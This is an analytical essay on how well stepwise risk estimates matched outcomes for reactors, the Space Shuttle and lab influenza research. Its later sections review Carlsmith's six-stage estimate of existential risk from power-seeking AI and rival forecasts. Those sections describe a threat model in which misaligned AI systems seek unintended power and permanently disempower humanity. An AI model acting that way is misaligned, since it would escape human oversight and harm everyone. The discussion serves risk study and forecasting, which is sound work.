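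Accurate forecasters break questions down, but that habit may not be what makes them accurate. They also did better on tests of reasoning, worked harder and updated their forecasts more often. The project also assigned people to training at random, which comes closer to testing cause and effect. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years. But the course taught several techniques, including looking for comparable past cases and averaging different estimates, so the result doesn't show that decomposition improves accuracy, let alone that multiplying probabilities across a long list of stages does.

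## Engineering risk assessments compared with accident records

Engineers have estimated the chance of rare disasters step by step for half a century, and some of those disasters have since happened. Nuclear reactors and spacecraft have run long enough for the estimates to be compared with the accidents, though the accidents are few.

### From a burst pipe to a melted core

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which starts from an initiating event such as a burst cooling pipe. The assessor draws an event tree, which branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Every path that ends in disaster is a conjunctive chain, so she multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities that the safeguards on that path fail. Then she adds up the frequencies of these paths.

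Plants rarely need their emergency systems, so there are few records of those systems failing. The assessor therefore draws a fault tree for each system and traces its failure back to pumps, valves and operators, whose failures are frequent enough to count.

Suppose a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that both pumps need. If each pump independently fails 5% of the time and the valve fails 0.2% of the time, the cooling fails about 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.002, or 0.45%, of the time. Burst pipes would then lead to a core melt about 4.5 times in a million reactor-years. If power cuts followed by the failure of every backup add another 10 core melts in a million reactor-years, the total is about 14.5.

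The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full-scale assessment of this kind. It took 60 people, three years and about four million dollars. After screening thousands of accident paths, the team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By then, commercial reactors of the types it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. The team admitted it couldn't prove it had included every path, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the risk.

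In a 1957 poll, experts directly estimated the chance of a worse accident, in which the coolant, the emergency cooling and the containment all fail. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they put it at around one in a million per reactor-year, and such an accident could kill 3,400 people. The worst accident in the 1975 study would kill 3,300 people and had an estimated probability of about one in a billion. This stepwise estimate is a thousand times lower, but it is for an accident that also requires unlucky weather and many people living nearby, which the experts may not have allowed for.

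### Counting the meltdowns

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, counted three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two came within 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate, but a count that stops soon after an accident makes accidents look more common than they are.

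Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, counted each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately. Their total of five accidents gives an estimate of one in 3,000, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. They noted that people disagree about whether Fukushima should count three times and whether Chernobyl should count at all. The table shows how much the estimate depends on these choices, and its last column gives the chance of at least as many accidents as were counted if one in 20,000 was correct.

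| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance if the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every damaged reactor | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | – |
| Every accident | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Every accident except Chernobyl | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 17% |
| US accidents only | 1 | 4,300 | 1 in 4,300 | 19% |

The first row has no percentage because a single tsunami struck all three Fukushima reactors, so their failures weren't independent. In the other rows the prediction looks too low, but only the second row's record would be surprising if the prediction was right. The 1975 team put an uncertainty of a factor of five either way on its probabilities for fatal accidents. If the same uncertainty applied to core melts, one in 5,000 would fall within the range.

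WASH-1400 assessed US water-cooled reactors of its day, so Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of another type, is a poor test of it. According to the forum post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, the study did not analyse the Three Mile Island design either. The comparison also depends on what counts as a core melt. More than two years after Three Mile Island, the letter *Comments on "WASH-1400"* still referred to the absence of any core melt in a light-water reactor, the usual Western type, but later studies count the accident as a core melt.

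The letter disputed a 1981 paper by G. S. Lellouche, which claimed that the 1975 figure could not be too low and that experience limited any extra uncertainty to a factor of four. The reply from Lellouche's side, *Further Information on "WASH-1400"*, reported that further work supported the limit at confidence levels below 75% but not at 95%.

Near misses provide more data than meltdowns. The tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also caused major flooding at Fukushima Daini, a few miles away, but one of Daini's four outside power lines survived and the operators kept control. For each such event, analysts estimate the probability that it would have become a meltdown. They then add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. Using this method for the United States since 1980, Wheatley and colleagues got about 0.6 meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years, close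 to the 0.5 predicted in 1975.

From near misses between 1969 and 1979, regulators estimated a rate of 23 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, nearly fifty times the predicted rate. But US reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, so that accident alone could account for most of the estimate. The regulators counted it as a certain core melt, although a stuck valve might have closed in time to prevent one.

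The method also isn't an independent check, because analysts use PRA models to judge how close each near miss came to disaster. Between 2000 and 2010, the US regulator's models left out 30% of the country's significant near misses.

The campaign group WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* quotes Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette as saying that studies of actual accidents have "almost universally" found that probabilistic risk assessment dramatically underestimates the risk. Yet Wheatley and Sornette also worked on the 2018 analysis, which supports current estimates below 1 in 10,000 for US plants. Both conclusions could be right if early assessments were too low and the plants later improved. Neither is strong evidence about the newest designs. The manufacturer of one such design claimed one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years, which the world's 400 or so reactors would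 take 4,000 years to accumulate.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew 135 Space Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The estimates below don't all cover the same part of the flight, but they differ by far more than that can explain.

| Estimate | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| Wiggins company, 1979–82: loss during launch | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Teledyne, 1983: booster failure | About 1 in 100 |
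| Johnson Space Center, 1985: fracture of a booster's case or joints | 1 in 100,000 |
| Planning Research Corporation, 1988: loss before releasing the payload | 1 in 78 |
| Limited assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA's retrospective figure for the first flight, 2011 | 1 in 12 |
| The record | 1 in 68 |

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) shows that the lowest failure estimates came from a committee's judgment and a table for converting words to numbers, not from multiplying many small probabilities. Wiggins analysts had found that earlier solid-fuel rockets failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. A committee overseeing the work decided that newer boosters would be better and chose 1 in 1,000 for each, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. Teledyne reexamined the records and estimated about 1 in 100. At the Johnson Space Center, analysts labelled a fracture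 "remote" and used a table to convert the word to 1 in 100,000. Soon after the Challenger accident, NASA's chief engineer still defended that figure, which he said was also the design objective.

Two losses in 135 flights rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, which would have made the chance of even one loss about 1 in 700. They don't show whether 1 in 78 was a better estimate than 1 in 234, because even at the lower risk there would be about an 11% chance of at least two losses.

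NASA's retrospective figure is also an estimate. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied the risk model that NASA had built up over thirty years to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues report her result for the first flight as 1 in 12, but a newspaper article that Westgard (2011) quotes in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. At the newspaper's rates, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights was 2.6, and NASA had one. The chance of one loss or none was about 25%, so the retrospective figures may be right or somewhat too high.

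Hamlin found that the risk barely fell during those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell after each accident, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start. It rose once, by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam and more debris began hitting the spacecraft.

Benjamin and colleagues then asked what the same model would have shown without the lessons engineers learned from the two accidents. They estimated that just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. This factor measures how much those lessons changed the estimate, not the error of any assessment NASA actually made.

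### Paths, shared causes and people

In both Shuttle losses, a failure in one part of the vehicle damaged another. On Challenger, hot gas leaked through a booster joint and struck the fuel tank. On Columbia, foam from the tank punctured the wing. Testing parts separately tends to miss such interactions, and testing the whole vehicle hundreds of times costs too much. An assessment that omits these interactions gives only a lower bound on the risk.

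Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because the control room's instruments didn't let the operators diagnose the problem, a failure the 1975 calculation had not included. Benjamin and colleagues classed only Fukushima as a known kind of risk. Counting only that accident gives one meltdown in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. On this reading, the engineers estimated the risk from the accident paths they listed fairly well, but underestimated the total because they left some paths out. However, the researchers classified the accidents after they had happened, and one accident is little evidence that the estimates for the listed paths were right.

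Safeguards can also fail together. Each joint in the Shuttle's boosters had a second O-ring, a rubber seal, in case the first one failed, but cold affected both. O-ring damage had been more common on cold launches, and NASA launched Challenger on a record cold day. Hot gas burnt through both seals in one of the joints.

Suppose a pump fails 1% of the time, and one failure in twenty has a cause that disables every pump in the building. The table compares the chance that all the pumps fail with the chance an assessor would calculate by treating the failures as independent.

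| Pumps | Treated as independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 2,000 |

Adding a third pump makes the calculated risk a hundred times smaller but barely reduces the true risk. The more backups an assessor includes in the multiplication, the more her estimate depends on the chance that a single cause disables all of them.

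Modern assessments try to include such causes. The PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland includes 350 groups of components that could fail together, over 200 initiating events and 142 human actions. Its documentation runs to more than 10,000 pages but still can't show that the list of possible accidents is complete.

Human actions are hard to include in these models because people can do things that nobody listed. The Chernobyl operators took wrong actions of a kind that the risk analyses of the time did not cover. Failures to take a required step are easier to list, but an assessor may misjudge their probability. One method for estimating human error multiplies that probability by five when people constantly have too little time.

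Benjamin and colleagues proposed adding a margin for what an assessment misses. They also looked at rockets, which failed in 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999. The early risk from all causes was about ten times the risk from known causes for the Soviet Soyuz family, three times for the American Atlas, and about equal to it for Delta, which used proven technology. The total risk typically halved after about 40 flights. For a new system, they advised adding between one and nine times the known risk, with the largest margins for new technology developed in a hurry.

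The "known" risk for the rockets was inferred from how failure rates changed over time, so those ratios don't compare predictions with outcomes. The pattern still gives reason to doubt estimates of existential risk. Engineers remove hidden dangers from rockets by flying them and fixing what fails, but nobody could try again after an existential catastrophe.

### Estimates that proved too pessimistic

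During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated for NASA that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely was below 5%. Six of the seven crews that set out to land did so and returned safely. If each crew had had a 5% chance, the probability of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million.

General Electric's estimate may have been more accurate at the time than the record suggests. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, credits Apollo's success to engineers whose alarm at the danger led them to design cautiously. A frightening estimate can therefore prompt precautions that help make it wrong. NASA's administrator feared that the numbers would do irreparable harm if they became public, and ended the risk analysis. Jones argues that Apollo's success then seemed to vindicate this decision,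 and that NASA designed the Shuttle without knowing how dangerous it was.

Reactor assessments have contained errors in this direction too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NUREG-1150* found interdependent systems and shared causes of failure that the 1975 team had recognised less well. It also removed some deliberately cautious assumptions from earlier work and found new ways for operators to stop an accident before the core was damaged.

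As with forecasts, it is harder to notice when a reactor estimate is too high than when it is too low. If the true risk of a core melt had been 1 in 100,000 instead of the 1 in 20,000 estimated in 1975, there would most likely have been no melts. But there was nearly a half chance of no melts even if the 1975 estimate was right, so a record without melts would have been only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

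### Influenza in the laboratory

The same methods led to a well-known disagreement about a possible global catastrophe. Laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshi Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made dangerous influenza viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, and other scientists feared that one might infect a worker and cause a pandemic.

*Gain-of-Function Research* presents both of the disputed estimates. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used infection records from laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. They estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such work, and that the pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and estimated one pandemic in 33 billion years. His figure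 is between 3 million and 33 million times lower.

Each estimate is the chance that a worker is infected times the chance that the infection starts a pandemic. According to Klotz (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infection starts a pandemic at 5% to 60%. Their combined estimate therefore implies about one infection per 500 laboratory-years.

With those inputs, even the lower pandemic figure gives one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years. To reach Fouchier's figure of one per 33 billion, the extra safeguards must together cut the risk by a factor of more than 3 million, as six or seven independent tenfold reductions would. Even excellent precautions could fall far short of that. If there is one chance in 10,000 that a single mistake, such as a worker taking a live sample for a dead one, gets past all the safeguards, they can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 10,000.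 The result is then at least one pandemic per 100 million laboratory-years, over 300 times the rate Fouchier calculated.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier objected to using general estimates to judge his research. This is reasonable, because a laboratory with better equipment and training should have fewer infections than average. In *Reply to "Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) questioned how much these additional measures reduced the risk. They also cited three infections in 634,500 hours of work at a set of US government laboratories, or about a 1% risk for every 2,000 hours. Klotz added that other laboratories doing such research were unlikely to be as careful as Fouchier's.

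In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, Fouchier (2015) answered that Klotz had given no scientific basis for adjusting the numbers to the precautions in place, and called this the key challenge in the debate. Both sides face this challenge, because using the average record ignores the effect of the extra precautions, while multiplying by a factor for each precaution assumes that the factors are known and that the precautions fail independently.

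A record with no accidents gives only an upper limit on the accident rate. If a laboratory has had no infections in n years, its true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of having none. Thirty years without an infection therefore rule out only yearly rates above about 10%. Lipsitch and Inglesby made this point about US laboratories that had reported no accidental viral infections with the most tightly regulated agents from 2004 to 2010. They added that infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories commonly fail to report them.

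The two sides also disagreed about whether an infection would spread. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that US laboratories recorded 11 infections of all kinds between 2004 and 2010, none of which passed to another person. Even with no spread in 11 cases, the chance of spread per infection could be above 20%, and viruses that researchers have selected for transmission might spread more easily than the average agent. Fouchier said that research had never triggered a virus pandemic. CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) replied that this was hard to reconcile with evidence about an H1N1 influenza strain, which Kawaoka himself had helped to describe.

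*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports a later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. If forty laboratories shared the lowest figure equally, each would still have more than 16,000 times the risk Fouchier calculated. Gryphon's figure is also a stepwise estimate, not an observation, so it can't prove him wrong.

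Accident records won't show which of these estimates is right any time soon, but the reactor and Shuttle cases give reasons to distrust the smallest, Fouchier's. It multiplies the effects of safeguards that the same person or the same mistake could defeat. It is also so low that the chance of a flaw in the argument is larger than the estimate itself. If there is only a 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is right, the combined risk is at least one in a million a year, about 33,000 times Fouchier's estimate. This doesn't show that their figure is correct, and for an unusually careful laboratory it may well be too high.

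### Adapting the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of PRA for general-purpose AI systems. An assessor looks for hazards by working through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world. She traces paths from each hazard to harm in society, judges the likelihood and severity, and records her evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

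The researchers explain that they had to adapt the reactor method because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Engineers can do this with a power grid by looking up how often its generators, lines and breakers fail. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Assessors therefore place likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of calculating exact figures.

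The systematic search for hazards addresses omitted paths, which Benjamin and colleagues thought were the most important error, but like the 1975 study, it can't guarantee a complete list. Writing down assumptions would make it harder to repeat what a committee did with the Shuttle's boosters, when it replaced a failure rate of about 1 in 50 with 1 in 1,000. Tracing harm through society also includes human behaviour, which early reactor models covered in little detail.

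Shared causes of failure remain difficult to assess. The framework asks assessors to consider how hazards interact, but assessors have no failure counts from which to estimate how often one cause would defeat several safeguards. For instance, if a developer uses one AI system to check another and both learned from similar data, the checker may miss exactly the mistakes the other makes.

Estimating probabilities in bands avoids false precision but doesn't prevent bias. If an assessor puts each of three successive stages at 1% to 10%, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. If her bands are ten times too low at every stage, the product will be a thousand times too low, and there is no accident record to check it against.

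## Step-by-step and direct estimates of existential risk from AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the danger from AI into six stages that would all have to happen by 2070. It gives each stage a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who commented on the report, and a group of superforecasters later estimated their own probabilities for the same stages.

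The report is about AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so if such a system is misaligned, with goals its developers didn't intend, it might seek power that nobody meant it to have.

| Stage, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters (medians) |
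|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
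| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

The highest product is more than 300 times the lowest.

### Carlsmith's estimate and his own checks

Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty a probability of only 40%. He expected fully safe systems to be hard to build, but thought testing would expose many of the dangerous ones before anyone used them. He also gave disempowerment 40%, because $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far less severe than humanity losing control of its future.

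He called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the stages, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Small disagreements about each stage can produce such a range. If six stages are equally probable, their product is 1% when each has a probability of 46%, 5% at 61%, and 40% at 86%.

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers for rough probabilities of loosely defined claims, so some of their disagreement may come from understanding the stages differently. Carlsmith thought the overall probability of disempowerment was less ambiguous than the stages leading to it, which is one advantage of a direct estimate.

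He listed three possible biases in his method, all of which critics of long chains had raised: failing to imagine the earlier stages as really true, avoiding very high probabilities, and leaving out other routes. He added that a short argument risks the opposite bias, because it can hide how many things must happen.

Carlsmith had two other reasons to favor a lower estimate. He suspected that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with had become interested in it because they were worried. He said he had tried, hazily, to allow for both in his numbers.

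Carlsmith would have added one or two percentage points for routes outside the six stages, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. He left out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as people misusing AI.

In a later discussion, he explained why he thought the allowance could be small. Almost any such catastrophe would include the timelines stage and the last three stages, so the missing routes had to involve weak incentives or easy alignment. On his numbers, 44% of possible histories leave the chain at one of those two stages. Adding one or two percentage points therefore implies that catastrophe follows in 2% to 5% of those histories, compared with 25% of the histories in which incentives are strong and alignment is hard.

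Some readers found this too optimistic. One pointed out that even if alignment needed only a little extra computing power, companies that paid for it might lose out to companies that didn't. Carlsmith doubted that such routes made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, the total risk would be about 10%, and catastrophe would follow in about 12% of the histories that leave the chain at those points.

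As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three stages: the systems become feasible (65%), alignment is hard (35%), and the systems then cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. If extra stages had been lowering his answer, merging them should have raised it. Yet he gave the merged final stage 20%, although the three stages it replaced multiply to 25%. Part of the difference is because the 20% also covers cases without strong incentives.

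Carlsmith also reworded each stage as its opposite, in case people give low probabilities to any claim to seem sceptical. With this wording, he estimated the chance of avoiding the catastrophe at about 95%. He put little trust in any of these checks because he had deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions and was already used to thinking in terms of the six stages.

### Soares's objections

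Soares thought 5% was far too low. His probabilities for the three stages of the short version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he believed the real risk was higher.

He objected to the method as well as the numbers. He argued that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability of about 50%, so a six-stage argument tends toward 1.6% and a three-stage argument toward 12.5%, whatever the subject. He noticed that Carlsmith's answer of 5% lies between the two and worried that it mostly reflected the form of the argument.

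Carlsmith's numbers give this only limited support. They range from 40% to 95%. The short version's estimate was slightly lower than the long version's, whereas a simple pull toward 50% would have made it eight times higher. This is only weak evidence against Soares because Carlsmith had adjusted the versions to agree.

Soares also tested himself. He guessed that his six-stage answer would be lower than his three-stage one, then quickly wrote down the six numbers in the table. They multiply to 69% (odds of 2.2 to 1), compared with 77% (3.3 to 1) for his three-stage answer. He took the gap as a sign that he too had failed to adjust the later stages enough, but his expectation may have influenced the numbers he chose.

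His two answers differ from each other much less than he differs from Carlsmith. The product of his estimates for the same six stages is 13 times Carlsmith's, mostly because his estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment are each more than twice as high. So the two disagreed mainly about AI, unless the six-stage form had already lowered Carlsmith's numbers for individual stages.

One such disagreement was about warning signs. Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so people would seldom get a warning. He expected them to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had with the coronavirus pandemic, after which governments still allowed risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction after Chernobyl and Three Mile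 Island. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he expected research bans and intense international cooperation.

The reworded versions did not reassure Soares. If catastrophe requires six things to happen, there are six ways to escape it, and restating each stage as its opposite doesn't change that. He wanted Carlsmith to consider a chain in which survival requires several things to go right. If it requires three, and a cautious person gives them probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving.

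Carlsmith replied that the answer then depends mainly on whether survival needs all three. He thought humanity might survive even if powerful AI came early, or if a mediocre research community faced an easy version of the problem.

He also rejected any general rule about the number of stages. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you does require several unlikely events, so multiplying their probabilities is correct. When the stages share a common cause, he thought the estimator should make that cause a separate stage. In Trump's case, that stage might have been Trump being an unusually effective campaigner.

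Carlsmith suggested that several steps in an estimate of AI risk could share a common cause, such as very rapid growth in AI capabilities, general incompetence in society's response, or the pessimists simply being right about most things. But he didn't see why the technical difficulty of alignment should be related to how soon powerful AI arrives.

In May 2022, he added a note to the report that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't specify in the note which stages he had changed. He had told Soares that he was considering raising the probability of disempowerment, because people might often lose control completely in worlds with a trillion dollars of damage. Raising that probability from 40% to 78% would alone bring the product to 10%.

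### Do pessimists give high numbers at every stage?

As evidence that people's answers share a common source, AronT used the published reviews of Carlsmith's report. AronT calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers for each pair of the six stages, and 13 of the 15 correlations were positive. If the correlations had been independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of at least 13 being positive would have been 0.4%.

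However, as AronT pointed out, the correlations aren't independent, because each stage appears in five of the 15 pairs. AronT also admitted that the result might not have appeared in the essay if it had been the opposite.

Another problem is how AronT prepared the data. Soares's figures covered three stages, so AronT divided them into equal parts, which gave Soares about 97% or 98% for each of the last five stages. With so few reviewers, one person who gives very high answers throughout can make many of the correlations positive. AronT also left out one anonymous reviewer.

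Even reliable correlations would show only that some reviewers are more worried than others at several stages, not that any reviewer had failed to adjust the estimates for later stages to account for the earlier ones. Reviewers with good reasons to expect alignment to be hard and failures to be frequent would produce the same pattern.

The superforecasters' medians were higher than Carlsmith's estimates for each of the first three stages and lower for each of the last three, so neither was consistently more pessimistic. The probabilities for the first three stages multiply to 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith, while those for the last three multiply to 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith.

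### The superforecasters' two answers

Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes the superforecasters' exercise, which the company Good Judgment ran with funding from Open Philanthropy. The superforecasters first made their forecasts in isolation. Others then joined them on a shared platform where they could challenge each other, and everyone could revise their forecasts in May 2023.

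The superforecasters' final medians for the six stages multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their 1% median for the whole catastrophe. Estimating in stages may have made their answers too low, but this gap alone doesn't prove it.

But the gap could have appeared even if all of them were consistent. Suppose three people judge two stages. One gives 5% and 80%, another gives 80% and 5%, and the third gives 5% to both. Their overall probabilities are 4%, 4% and 0.25%, so the median is 4%. The median for each stage is 5%, and these multiply to 0.25%, a sixteenth of the overall median. The product of group medians can also be too high, as in the example at the start.

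The survey described the multiple-stage fallacy to each reviewer, then asked whether multiplying the reviewer's numbers gave a significantly different answer from a direct estimate, and in which direction. Carlsmith's discussion of the results quotes the question but doesn't report how many reviewers gave each answer. Such a count would need careful interpretation, because reviewers learned from the question which direction of error critics suspected.

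If most reviewers did say that their direct estimates were higher than their step-by-step ones, random noise in judgement could be the reason. In the noise model, noise inflates direct estimates of very unlikely events more than it inflates estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

The superforecasters also answered a shorter version of the question. Their median forecasts were a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that an out-of-control system would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The 2.4% is consistent with the 1% because it covers another 130 years and uses a different definition of advanced AI.

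The six-stage version also had problems with definitions. One superforecaster gave two sets of numbers because the report's phrase "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets. Another's written answers included "less than 0.5%" and "no answer", which the original data had recorded as 0.01%. Correcting such an entry hardly changes a median, but it can greatly change the product of one person's answers.

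The last stage is whether it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to take power from humanity. This isn't really a forecast, because the answer depends partly on what one thinks makes a future good. The superforecasters gave this stage 40%, and Carlsmith gave it 95%. Using his figure would have raised the product of their stage estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%. Carlsmith considered this largely a philosophical question and saw less reason to defer to good forecasters on it.

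Carlsmith did not change his mind much. Few of the superforecasters' written arguments persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on distant events, and he already knew that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view, reasoning that if high estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, low ones should make him less worried, but he gave no new estimate.

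### A second group of forecasters

Members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record in public competitions, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weeks. Most of them then estimated at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many estimated at least 10%.

In 2022, the group published direct forecasts from 11 members. Their combined estimate was a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first, and individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Five of the members had not been closely involved in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, before they joined the group. The combined estimate of those five was 14%.

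Samotsvety published no numbers for Carlsmith's six stages, but its forecasts can be combined into a two-stage estimate. Its members put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2100 at 73%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrived by 2070. Multiplying these gives 28%, slightly more than their direct estimate of 25%. For the five less involved members, the figures are 77% and 23%, which multiply to 18%, compared with a direct estimate of 14%.

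The match is only rough, because the 38% includes catastrophes other than a takeover, which raises the product, and assumes that AI arrives by 2070, which might make AI more dangerous than if it came later. Still, the comparison gives no sign that multiplying lowered the answer. The table lists this comparison with the other estimates for AI, including those from the survey behind *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which used stages adapted from Carlsmith's.

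| Who | More steps | Fewer steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Six: 5.1% | Three: 4.6% |
| Soares | Six: 69% | Three: 77% |
| Superforecasters | Six: 0.2% | Direct: 1% |
| Survey of 42 people | Six: 18.7% | Direct: 23.2% |
| Samotsvety, all 11 | Two: 28% | Direct: 25% |
| Samotsvety, five less involved members | Two: 18% | Direct: 14% |

Only Carlsmith's and Soares's rows compare two answers from a single person, and both knew about the suspected bias. The other rows combine many people's answers, so the method of combining them could explain some of the difference. In every row except the superforecasters', the two answers are within a factor of 1.3 of each other, while different people's answers to similar questions vary far more.

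In the same discussion of Carlsmith's report, one experienced forecaster defended splitting questions into steps, though the longest chain he remembered using had four. He thought that people forecasting world politics tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. For example, a border clash makes war seem likely, but working through the steps from clash to war usually lowers the estimate, in his view correctly. If direct estimates of AI catastrophe are also too high, a lower stepwise estimate would be an improvement. Forecasters can check whether the lower estimate is more accurate for border clashes, but not for AI catastrophe.

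### Direct estimates and how the question is put

In a survey that was part of the research around the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question was worded differently. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022, paying experts and superforecasters to forecast extinction and try to persuade each other. Its researchers hadn't expected the wording to affect the public's answers so much.

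One of the institute's employees thought the choice between percentages and odds probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to thinking in small probabilities. A reader replied that the effect on participants could be far weaker than on the public and still be enormous. If switching from percentages to odds lowered superforecasters' answers only a thousandfold, their estimates of extinction risk from AI would become negligible.

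The survey also changed two things at once by asking for "1-in-X" odds and giving examples of very rare events. Someone proposed using more common events as examples, such as coin flips and shared birthdays, to learn which change had made the difference.

A step-by-step estimate depends less on this choice, because forecasters can reach a small total without having to give a small number for any stage. The superforecasters' lowest median for any stage was 5%, which is easy to give as a percentage, but the product of the stages was 0.2%. Whether that total is more accurate than a direct estimate depends on how well they judged the stages.

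Wording can't explain every difference between direct estimates. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said their revisions weren't due to the arguments they had heard.

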